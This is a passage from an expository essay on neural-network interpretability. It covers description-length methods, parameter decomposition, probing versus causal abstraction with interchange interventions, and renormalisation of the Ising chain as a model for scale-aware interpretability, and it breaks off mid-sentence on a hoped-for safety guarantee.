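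Noise can also produce modules. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input, so an ideal modular network would have four separate channels. Without noise, or with the same amount of noise in every neuron, the networks mixed the inputs and separated them later. When the noise grew with a neuron's activity, four channels formed.

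We can see why from the error that noise adds to the output. If a neuron in the last hidden layer has activity h, and its noise has variance σ²|h|^α, then it adds

σ² · |h|^α · Σ w²

to the expected squared error, where the sum runs over its outgoing weights w. When α = 0, the noise doesn't depend on activity, and the total is just a penalty on the squared weights. Mixing the neurons together by a rotation leaves that total unchanged, so there's no reason to keep them separate. When α is 1 or 2, the penalty also depends on how active each neuron is, and mixing can make it larger. This isn't sufficient by itself, because a linear network with α = 2 did not become modular.

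Both studies trained networks under conditions that gave individual neurons a special role. Dorrell and colleagues did not allow negative activity, and Qian and colleagues used noise that depended on each neuron's activity. Without such a condition, a network could keep its computations separate along directions that don't line up with neurons, and a search for groups of neurons would miss that separation. Even with the right kind of noise, Qian and colleagues' networks needed exponentially more training examples as the number of separate inputs grew.

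## Can the shortest description of a network pick out its parts?

A search for groups of neurons misses computations that run along other directions in activation space. We can search more widely by allowing any division of a network into parts, and choosing the division that lets us describe the network's behaviour most briefly. This is an application of the minimum description length principle, which says that the best model of some data minimises

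L(model) + L(data | model),

where L counts bits. The first term is the cost of stating the model, and the second is the cost of stating what the model leaves unexplained. Here the data are the network's behaviour, and the model is a list of its parts.

Suppose we have divided a network into 100 components, and a particular input needs only three of them. Marking every component as on or off takes 100 bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose three components from 100, so naming the right three takes log2 161,700, or about 17 bits. If another division needed 50 of its 100 components on each input, naming them would take about 96 bits, almost as many as marking every component.

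Minimizing this count alone gives a trivial answer, which is to treat the whole network as one component. That component is always on, so naming it takes no bits. We therefore also have to penalize the size of the components in use, and the answer can depend on how heavily we penalize it.

### Sparse autoencoders as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used description length to judge sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. We send the dictionary once, and then, for each list of activations, we send the active entries and their strengths. If L0 of the D entries are active and each strength takes B bits, a list costs at most about

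L0 · (B + log2 D).

The cost of the dictionary itself is fixed, so it matters little when there is a lot of data.

For one GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 entries, of which 65 are active at a time, this comes to 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per strength. Sending the 768 activations directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, the dictionary could have an entry for every possible 128-token text. Only one entry would be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied by the 7 bits for the strength instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favors the real dictionary, which captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact. Still, it illustrates why the shortest description should be sparse but not as sparse as possible.

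They also trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The entries of narrow dictionaries looked like small fragments of digits, and those of very wide ones looked like whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description had entries that looked like pen strokes, which several digits could share. A person might also describe digits by their strokes, but these resemblances were judged by eye on a simple dataset.

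Description length can also discourage some of the needless splitting that sparsity encourages. Suppose two properties are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each property, or three entries that are never active together: one for each property alone and one for both. The three entries are always sparser. If we encode each entry separately, the cost is the sum of their entropies:

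| How often both properties occur | Two entries | Three entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% of inputs | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

The combination now gets its own entry only if it is common enough.

But this doesn't solve the earlier problem of the "blue square". If three colours and three shapes are equally likely and independent, six separate entries take 5.5 bits and nine combined entries take 4.5, so the combined entries still give the shorter description. The code treats the entries as unrelated, so it uses bits to rule out red even when we already know the square is blue. A better code would use the fact that there is always exactly one colour and one shape. It would need log2 9, or 3.2 bits, with either dictionary, so we would have to choose between them by the size of the dictionary, which we had decided to ignore.

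The choice of code can also affect which concepts are favoured in other ways. Suppose half of all texts mention animals, and half of those mention birds. A code with separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" takes 1.62 bits per text on average. A code with an entry for "animal" that sends "bird" or "not bird" only when that entry is active takes 1.5 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the hierarchical code is always shorter in such cases, although it uses more active entries.

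A short description can also be impossible to understand, as Demski pointed out about ordinary compression. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require what they call independent additivity, meaning that we can understand each feature separately and understand several together by adding up their explanations. Without it, a reader of the GPT-2 dictionary might have to consider over 300 million pairs of features. The requirement is sensible, but it comes from what people can cope with, not from the count of bits.

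### Splitting the weights

A dictionary describes the results of a network's computation, but not the machinery that produces them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the principle to the weights instead. They treat all the weights as one long list θ and look for components P1, …, PC that add up to it:

θ = P1 + P2 + … + PC.

Each component is a list as long as θ, so it can involve many neurons and several layers. The aim is to minimise the description length of the components that each input needs:

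Σ (log2 C + α · rank(P_c)),

where the sum runs over the active components. The first term is the cost of naming a component. Rank is the number of independent directions that a weight matrix reads from, added up over the layers, and α is the charge in bits for each one.

The penalty α determines when two components should count as one. Suppose two of 100 components have rank one and are active equally often. Merging them saves 6.6 bits whenever both are active, because we need to name only one component, but adds α bits whenever only one is active. If α is 7, merging shortens the description overall when the second component is active in at least 68% of the cases where the first one is. If α is 1, 23% is enough. If α is zero, everything merges into the original network, and if it is very large, every component has rank one. Braun and colleagues describe α as setting the resolution of the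 decomposition. The principle therefore gives a range of decompositions, from coarse to fine, and someone has to choose among them by setting α.

Neither the number of active components nor their rank changes smoothly, so gradient descent can't minimise this cost directly. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, uses three substitutes:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
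- The minimality loss measures how much the output changes when the network runs on only the k components that seem most important for the input. The method estimates importance from gradients.
- The simplicity loss penalises the rank of the active components through Σ |λ|^p, where the λ are the strengths of a matrix's separate directions (its singular values) and p is less than 1.

A decomposition can do well on the first two losses and still have nothing to do with how the network works. Suppose we train a separate small network for each task, use these networks as components, and add a last component equal to θ minus all the others. The components add up to θ, and each task needs only one of them. To rule this out, we have to require that the unused components can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. This example fails that requirement because removing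 only the last component would leave all the small networks running at once.

### Toy networks with known answers

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks for which they thought they knew the right components. One network compresses five features into two dimensions and reconstructs them, so it has to use superposition. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, and these columns should be the components. The method found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right (cosine similarity 0.998), but they were about 11% too short. Standard matrix factorisations can't do this, because they find at most two components in a matrix with two rows.

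A harder test case is a network that computes 100 functions, x + max(0, x) for each of 100 inputs, with only 50 neurons. Each neuron contributes to several functions, so no grouping of neurons separates the functions. The method learned a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another function. The results were similar but messier when the 50 neurons were split across two layers.

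The method was expensive, since every component was as large as the network, and it worked only with carefully chosen settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the components with rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, which researchers can later group into larger components. Instead of fixing the number of active pieces in advance, they trained small networks to predict how necessary each piece is on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. They then multiplied the piece by

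m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. One loss keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights, two keep the output stable under this random shrinking (in all layers at once and in one layer at a time), and the last pushes every g towards zero. A piece can therefore keep a high g only if the network needs it.

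The stochastic method recovered the five columns with almost no error in length. In the network with 50 neurons, the attribution-based method had split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into 100 components, roughly one per function. The stochastic method instead found 50 pieces that were active together and seemed to form a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think a poor choice of k made the earlier answer wrong. They may well be right, but they had been unsure what the correct answer was for this matrix, and the stochastic method also split it into about 100 pieces when the penalty on g was too strong. This makes the toy networks a less independent test than they seem.

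### A small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their two main changes were to search for the combination of removals that did the most damage, in addition to trying random ones, and to penalise pieces that were active on many inputs. They added the penalty because rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity, since a single rank-one piece can combine two unrelated mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs.

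The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000. An average of 205 were active at each position in a text. Specifying which 205 of the 10,000 pieces are active takes roughly 1,400 bits, compared with 10,000 bits for listing every piece as on or off.

When the researchers gave the method eight times as much room, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, and their dictionaries grew almost in proportion to the room available. This is the best evidence so far that description length can avoid the arbitrary choice of dictionary size that Leask and colleagues found in sparse autoencoders. The pieces also often spanned several attention heads. For example, one pair helped several heads attend to the previous token.

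It's less clear how faithful the pieces are. The table shows the model's prediction error and the fraction of the original training compute needed to train a model that predicts equally well.

| What runs | Prediction error (lower is better) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
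| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These results are respectable next to the GPT-4 experiment mentioned earlier, which recovered about 10% after replacing the activations of a single layer, although such different models are hard to compare. Deliberately chosen removals are a bigger problem. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination and 40 after 320 steps, even though the search could interfere only with supposedly unnecessary pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every possible attack, because an attacker can exploit random noise from circuits that are effectively idle, but they have no firm rule for how much it should survive.

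One case study shows that the shortest sufficient description of a network can miss much of its computation. After an opening angle bracket and the letters "u, v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 55%. Fourteen pieces are enough to produce this prediction when everything else is off, but the prediction fails completely when an adversary can switch other pieces back on. A description that withstands the adversary needs 158 pieces, many of which carry information about the bracket from one position to another. In the original model, removing the second-layer attention pieces that write to the last position cuts the probability to 1.5%, so those pieces clearly matter.

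Bushnaq and colleagues raise the more basic concern that their method looks for a short description of the weights in use, while we want to understand the computation those weights perform, including how the pieces interact in nonlinear steps. They have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and they regard both rank and frequency as stand-ins for one.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, consider parameter decompositions non-unique unless something else constrains them. They decompose activations and weights together, and tie each weight component to the activation features that it reads or writes. In Qwen-3-8B, a model over a hundred times larger, they used this method to recover mechanisms behind the well-studied task of working out which person in a sentence receives something. Tying weights to features could make the components easier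 to interpret, but it also makes them depend on the choice of features, a problem that parameter decomposition was meant to avoid.

### What if the observer has limited time?

Allowing any computer program as a description and looking for the shortest would not fully remove the arbitrary choice of code, because the result would still depend somewhat on the programming language. Also, no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case. If one could, we could write a short program that finds and prints the first string whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string, and much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

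A shortest program might also take far too long to run. Finzi and colleagues address this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) by limiting the observer's computation. Among the models P that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises

L(P) + the average of −log2 P(X).

The length of the chosen model, L(P), is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure this observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to the observer.

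For example, suppose a secure random-number generator turns a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The seed determines the output, so the output's entropy is at most 128 bits. But an observer without time to find the seed can't distinguish the output from a million coin tosses, so its time-bounded entropy is about a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. This seems to me a promising response to the 2023 objection that ordinary information theory treats a scrambled message as equivalent to a readable one.

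It could also help with the related problem that deterministic processing never adds information in the usual sense. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the theory to markets, lists this among the puzzles that motivated the theory, since models can learn useful things from synthetic data and from playing against themselves. The same puzzle came up earlier with a network's activations, because the input fully determines them.

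Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can extract, but it doesn't divide that structure into parts, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that the structure needn't be relevant to any particular task. *Financial Epiplexity* points out that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse when the observer has the simulator's code, because little is left to learn. This is a problem for interpretability because researchers already have a network's code, in the form of its weights. If they have time to run the network, they can predict all its outputs without understanding how it works.

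## How can we tell that a network uses an abstraction and does not merely contain it?

When researchers use regression to recover belief states from a transformer's activations, they show that the activations contain information about those states. The network might still not use that information to compute its output.

Suppose two small networks add three digits, x, y and z. Each has two neurons between input and output:

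- The stepwise network has a neuron that holds x + y and another that holds z. Its output is their sum.
- The direct network has a total neuron that holds x + y + z, and its output copies this number. It also has a spare neuron that holds x + y, but nothing reads it.

Both networks always give the right answer and both contain x + y, but only the stepwise network uses it.

### What a probe can measure

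A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as a way to estimate the mutual information I(T;R) between a property T and a representation R. If all digits are equally likely, x + y has an entropy of about 4.0 bits. A probe could recover all 4.0 bits from either of our networks.

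The input contains the same 4.0 bits. By the data processing inequality, no function f of the input X can contain more information about T than X does:

I(T;f(X)) ≤ I(T;X).

Each layer is a function of the input, so it can't contain more information about a concept than the input does. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) lists this among the properties of information theory that clash with our intuitions about machine learning.

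A layer loses no information about its input if it never gives two different inputs the same activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that transformers with random weights almost surely meet this condition, if we ignore rounding. An untrained network can therefore contain complete information about every property of its input.

Mutual information also stays the same when an encoding is reversibly scrambled, even if the concept becomes harder to read, so *Conditional probing* (2021) concludes that probes should instead measure usable information, which is what a limited probe can extract. Processing can increase usable information, so we can credit a layer with making a concept easier to read. Epiplexity similarly limits the observer's computing time.

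But usable information doesn't show that the network uses the concept. In the direct network, even the simplest probe can read x + y from the spare neuron.

### Swapping one activation

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses an abstraction by replacing an activation with the value it has on another input. Suppose we think a network computes x + y and then adds z. We choose a base input of (1, 2, 3), for which the answer is 6, and a source input of (4, 6, 9), for which x + y is 10.

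1. Run the network on 4, 6, 9 and record the activation that we think holds x + y.
2. Run it on 1, 2, 3, but overwrite that activation with the recorded one.
3. If we're right, the network now has 10 in place of 1 + 2, so it should output 10 + 3 = 13.

The table shows what happens in the two networks.

| Network | Activation we swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | The neuron that holds x + y | 13 |
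| Direct | The spare neuron | 6 |
| Direct | The total neuron | 19 |

Swapping the spare neuron's activation has no effect, and swapping the total neuron's activation changes the output to the source input's answer. We would repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This test is more specific than interventional information, which could show that an activation affects the output but not that it has the effect x + y should have.

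*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. The swap also tests the other two, because it makes the stepwise network treat 1 + 2 as 10 and give the corresponding wrong answer.

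### From one swap to a causal abstraction

A causal abstraction is a simpler causal model whose interventions match interventions on the network. To define it, we need a map τ from states of the network to values of the simpler model's variables, and a map ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the model. For every intervention i that we allow,

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the model under ω(i).

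It therefore makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the model.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement between two models does not show where the network represents each high-level variable. A constructive abstraction adds this information by assigning each high-level variable a separate group of neurons, possibly leaving some neurons unassigned.

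Trained networks rarely divide so neatly, because they spread information over many neurons. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that gives a layer's activations new coordinates, and then group the coordinates. In distributed alignment search, they choose how many coordinates to assign to each variable and train the map until swapping those coordinates gives the outputs that the high-level model predicts.

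One standard test is the hierarchical equality task. A network receives two pairs of objects and has to output "true" if both pairs match or both differ, and "false" if only one pair matches. Geiger and colleagues looked for variables such as "the first pair matches" in a network trained on this task. They couldn't find a group of neurons for each variable, but they found the variables after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

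### What if the map can be anything?

Sutter and colleagues proved that without limits on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. They restrict interventions to values that the network can reach through swaps, as researchers usually do in practice. The theorem has five assumptions:

- We could list all the possible inputs, as we could for texts or digital images.
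- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, each possible output results from some set of activations.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with its variables in the right order and at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

We can see how such a map works in the direct network. Let the first coordinate be the spare neuron, which holds x + y, and the second be the total neuron minus the spare neuron, which equals z. For the base input, both coordinates are 3. We swap in 10 for the first, leave the second at 3 and convert back to neurons. The spare neuron is now 10 and the total neuron is 13, so the network outputs 13.

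The swap works for every pair of inputs because the map does the second addition when it puts a new total into the total neuron. The direct network therefore only appears to add in two steps. If we deleted the spare neuron, the network would still add correctly, but it would have no separate variable for x + y to swap.

The proof builds such a map layer by layer. No layer loses information about the input, so the map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm and store these values in the leftover neurons. After a swap, the map sets the activations to values that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data.

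One experiment tested whether such maps can be learned, starting with a small network that solved the hierarchical equality task more than 99% of the time. With a flexible map, itself an invertible neural network, the swaps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, so an analyst who tried only those might conclude that the network had finished using the variables "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" by then. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

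The flexible maps didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for this algorithm, because the activations seemed to identify the first object.

They then studied Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the correct name using a single variable, which records the order of the names.

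Only the two larger models learned this task. The flexible maps nevertheless achieved 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map had near-perfect accuracy from the beginning. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only once that model was fully trained.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained models. The results on those models are more worrying for interpretability than the theorem. An untrained model has no learned algorithm for choosing names, so a perfect score must reflect what the map learned.

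### Which maps should count?

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. Later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information, so linear maps are more likely to find variables that the network can use. But they can miss variables stored in other ways. For example, Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol as a direction and its place in a sequence as the size of the activation along that direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place numbers on a helix.

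Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. The map that made the direct network look stepwise was linear. A rotation wouldn't have done this, but it would have if the spare neuron had held x + y − z. *Parasite Features* (2026) calls combinations of causally unrelated features that imitate a proposed variable "parasite features". In its experiments, rotations sometimes failed to find meaningful representations, while more flexible linear maps were more likely to find spurious ones. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

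*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts linear maps further, to those that can't amplify differences between activations. This prevents a map from relying on a signal that is too faint to matter to the network.

Another response is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible map failed on the new names. It had worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the failure.

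Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it. The map does let us control the network's output, but they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, we'd expect the same method to work for arrows. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as one that asks about prices in a different currency.

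This is probably the strongest reply, but it doesn't catch every mistake. The misleading map for the direct network works for numbers of any size, so testing it on larger numbers wouldn't expose it. We'd also have to check that each part the map relies on affects the output by itself. The spare neuron doesn't, so the map would fail this check.

A third option is to use linear maps only when there is independent evidence that the network stores a particular feature linearly, since a method that assumes linearity can't also be evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding this case by case. They found that the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely than the accuracy of flexible maps did, which makes linearity more plausible. But they couldn't turn this into a formal argument, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself,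 so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

Without a reason to assume linearity, we have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Description length would be a natural way to do this, by penalizing a map for the bits needed to state it. Researchers proposed this remedy and several others for probes, but never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

### Finding an abstraction without a hypothesis

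All these methods require someone to propose an algorithm, which is hard for tasks we don't understand. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) tries to learn the high-level variables from the low-level ones alone. It assumes that neurons affect one another only through a small number of unobserved factors, and proves that these factors then form a causal abstraction of the neurons.

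Several sets of factors could produce the same connections between neurons, so they add an anchor assumption. Every factor must have at least one neuron that influences only that factor, and at least one neuron that only that factor influences. For example, suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 influence neurons 4, 5 and 6 as follows:

| Neuron | Neurons it influences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 6 |
| 2 | 5 and 6 |
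| 3 | 4, 5 and 6 |

Neuron 3's list contains the lists of neurons 1 and 2, neither of which contains another list. Neurons 1 and 2 are therefore anchors, and their lists show what the two factors influence. Neuron 3 feeds both factors. Saulus and colleagues prove that the anchor assumption makes the connections between neurons and factors unique, apart from the order of the factors.

The values of the factors are harder to recover. In general, we can recover them only up to an arbitrary relabelling, though under some linearity assumptions only their scale and starting point remain unknown. In simulations where such assumptions held, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. In one group of these simulations, the correlations were between 0.73 and 0.93, and randomly mixing the learned factors lowered them to between 0.58 and 0.65.

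The anchor assumption is weaker than requiring every neuron to belong to only one factor, and Saulus and colleagues consider it reasonable for large networks. It still gives individual neurons a special role, and a network that spread every concept over many shared neurons might have no anchors.

The researchers tested the method on five small networks they had trained to tell whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. A person might do this by checking whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The researchers recorded each network's 96 hidden neurons on new numbers and looked for three factors. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 on average for the expected concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 5, 7 or 11.

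This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the expected concepts are related to the answer and the irrelevant ones aren't. Across all whole numbers, divisibility by 6 has a correlation of 0.45 with being even and 0.63 with divisibility by 3. A factor that tracked only the final answer would therefore correlate more with the expected concepts than with the irrelevant ones. The best evidence is a factor whose correlation with being even averaged 0.80. For divisibility by 3, the average was only 0.32, and Saulus and colleagues suggest that the networks may have used another strategy that works only up to a million.

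The paper does not test whether changing a discovered factor changes the network's answers as expected, but lists such experiments as future work. So we have evidence that the divisibility networks' activations contain these concepts, but not that the networks use them. The theory also assumes that we know the right number of factors.

### What natural latents would add

Natural latents could suggest which variables to look for before anyone examines the network. For the addition task, let one observable be the pair x and y, and the other the pair z and the answer. Then x + y is an exact natural latent. We can compute it from either observable, by adding x and y or by subtracting z from the answer, and the observables are independent once we know it. A researcher who hadn't thought of adding in two steps could find this candidate from the data alone.

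But pairing the digits in either of the two other ways makes x + z or y + z a natural latent instead. The data don't favour any of the three pairings, and the direct network uses none of the three sums. The translation guarantee doesn't show whether a network uses a sum either, because a network that stores all its inputs satisfies the guarantee whatever it does with them.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) draws a related distinction between two ways of simplifying a variable. We can merge values that have the same effects, or values whose differences give no information about their causes. In one example, adverts influence how people vote. If the adverts affect everyone in a group equally, the number of votes in favour contains all the information the votes carry about the adverts. But if a later decision depends on how one particular person voted,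 the count isn't enough to predict that decision. To claim that a network uses a concept, we need to know what effects the concept has within the network.

Interventions can provide this missing information. With the same base and source inputs as before, swapping the activation that holds the first sum should make the network output 13 if it first computes x + y, 15 if it first computes x + z, and 16 if it first computes y + z.

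## How do definitions that begin from physics differ?

Anyone who looks for a natural latent in the addition task must first decide how to pair the digits, and each pairing gives a different answer. Physicists who study a magnet or a fluid usually start with more information, because they know which parts are close together and how strongly neighbours interact. To learn how the material behaves at larger scales, they use renormalisation, which means coarse-graining the system repeatedly and tracking which parameters still matter.

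Some physicists and AI safety researchers hope to interpret neural networks in the same way. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this. It describes each round of renormalisation as two steps. Coarse-graining averages over the finest details, and rescaling then rewrites the remaining variables and parameters so that the new description still predicts the right large-scale measurements.

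### Removing every second spin

The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet. In one dimension it is a chain of spins, each +1 or −1, with the joint distribution

P(s) = (1/Z) · exp(K Σ s_i s_{i+1}).

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree, and it rises as the magnet gets colder.

To coarse-grain the chain, we can remove every second spin. Spin 2 interacts only with spins 1 and 3, so we add up the probabilities for its two values:

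Σ exp[K s2 (s1 + s3)] = 2 cosh[K(s1 + s3)].

This equals 2 cosh 2K if spins 1 and 3 agree and 2 if they differ. An ordinary coupling K′ between spins 1 and 3 would have the same effect if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which we can rewrite as

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with a new coupling. To rescale, we count each step along the new chain as one unit of distance, although it covers two old steps. If K = 1 at the start, tanh K falls from 0.76 to 0.58, so K′ is about 0.66.

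| Rounds | Old steps between neighbours | Coupling | Chance that neighbours agree | Information neighbours share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.26 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% | 0.08 bits |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.009 bits |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 51% | 0.0001 bits |

We can reach the same conclusion by measuring how much information distant spins share. In a long chain, spins n steps apart have a correlation of (tanh K)^n, a result that students derive in a tutorial from TU Dresden. At ten steps the correlation is 0.066, and the spins share about 0.003 bits. Each spin is in effect a copy of the one before it, with a 12% chance of error. Removing every second spin leaves out every second copy without changing the others.

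### Fixed points and universality

A fixed point is a set of parameter values that a round of renormalisation leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and another at infinite K, where they all agree. These match the two outcomes in Wentworth's slogan for the Telephone theorem, since the chain loses its information completely at K = 0 and conserves it perfectly at infinite K.

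Renormalisation also classifies small departures from a fixed point: those that grow are relevant, those that shrink are irrelevant, and those that do neither are marginal. When K is very large, neighbours disagree with a tiny probability q. One round changes this to 2q(1 − q), or about 2q, so the departure from q = 0 is relevant. Near K = 0, each round squares the small number tanh K, so the coupling shrinks and is irrelevant.

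Renormalisation gives a better account of the slow bit that caused trouble for the Telephone theorem, the one that flips with a probability of 0.1% per step. It tracks the loss of information at each distance, whereas the theorem describes only the end of that process. After seven rounds, neighbours are 128 original steps apart and the coupling is about 1.03, close to where our table starts. After three more rounds, nearly all the information is gone.

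Different systems can also become the same after coarse-graining. Suppose the couplings along a chain alternate between 2 and about 0.70. Removing every second spin multiplies the two values of tanh K, so all the new couplings are about 0.66. This is the same chain that we got from K = 1, and we couldn't tell which chain we started with by measuring the remaining spins. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) applies renormalisation to chains whose couplings alternate or follow a Fibonacci pattern.

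Universality means that many systems with different small-scale details flow to the same fixed point and behave alike at large scales. It is most striking at a critical point, where a material is about to change phase and correlations extend over very long distances. Universality resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it is a property of the systems that minds describe, and we can't infer from it what those minds will learn.

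The one-dimensional chain is unusually easy to renormalise because each spin has only two neighbours. If we remove spins from a two-dimensional grid in the same way, the remaining ones interact over longer and longer distances. Greenspan and colleagues note that the resulting description is exact but highly non-local. Even in physics, then, a poor coarse-graining rule can make a system harder to understand. Physicists can delete the long-range interactions by hand, but then the description no longer preserves the measurements exactly.

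### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues think that neural networks organise information at several scales, and that interpretability methods should keep track of which scale they describe. They don't claim that the networks are renormalisable in the strict sense that physicists use.

They distinguish between implicit and explicit renormalisation. Implicit renormalisation is coarse-graining that a network does itself, during training or while it processes an input. Their main example is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. When there is a lot of noise, only the overall composition of an image is visible, and edges and textures appear as the noise falls. The noise level therefore acts as a scale. Language models have several candidates for a scale, such as the length of text over which something stays constant, which might be pages for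 a topic but a few words for a point of grammar.

In explicit renormalisation, a researcher's tool does the coarse-graining. When a larger sparse autoencoder splits a "scientist" feature into features for Einstein and Turing, Greenspan and colleagues compare this to viewing a physical system at a finer resolution. On this view, it's less worrying that Leask and colleagues found no canonical dictionary size, because we wouldn't expect one resolution to suit every purpose. We would still need to know which resolutions match distinctions that the network makes. Greenspan and colleagues want the tool's cutoff, the finest detail it tries to resolve, to match the finest structure the network has learned.

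The most developed mathematics concerns kernels. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are from the network's point of view. We can break it down into modes, which are patterns across inputs, and each mode has an eigenvalue that measures its strength. In some very wide networks the kernel barely changes during training, and learning amounts to fitting a weighted sum of the modes. With n examples and noise of variance σ², a network of this kind learns roughly a fraction

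λ / (λ + σ²/n)

of a mode with eigenvalue λ. If σ² is 1 and there are 1,000 examples, the network learns 99% of a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.1, but only 9% of one with an eigenvalue of 0.0001.

The eigenvalues therefore rank the modes by relevance, and the amount of data sets a natural cutoff. Greenspan and colleagues describe work that averages over the modes too weak to be learned. These modes then affect the others only by changing the effective level of noise. On many real datasets, this method can predict how the error falls as the amount of data grows.

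It's unclear how much this tells us about the networks we most want to interpret. *Renormalization Redux*, a post on applying field theory to interpretability, explains that in the limit of infinite width a network can't learn new features, because its parameters stay close to where they started. Researchers have tried some of these ideas on the MNIST digits, but the post calls it a big accident that methods relying only on correlations can learn them. It suggests that modern AI systems aren't in this regime, but expresses hope that the theory can describe whatever a better interpretation leaves over.

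### The guarantee that physicists hope for

The main attraction of renormalisation for AI safety is the separation of scales, which means that small details can vary without much effect on large-scale behaviour. Suppose X measures something we care about, such as how likely a model is to help with a dangerous request. Greenspan and colleagues would like to prove that

|X(network with change δ) − X(network)| ≤ ε

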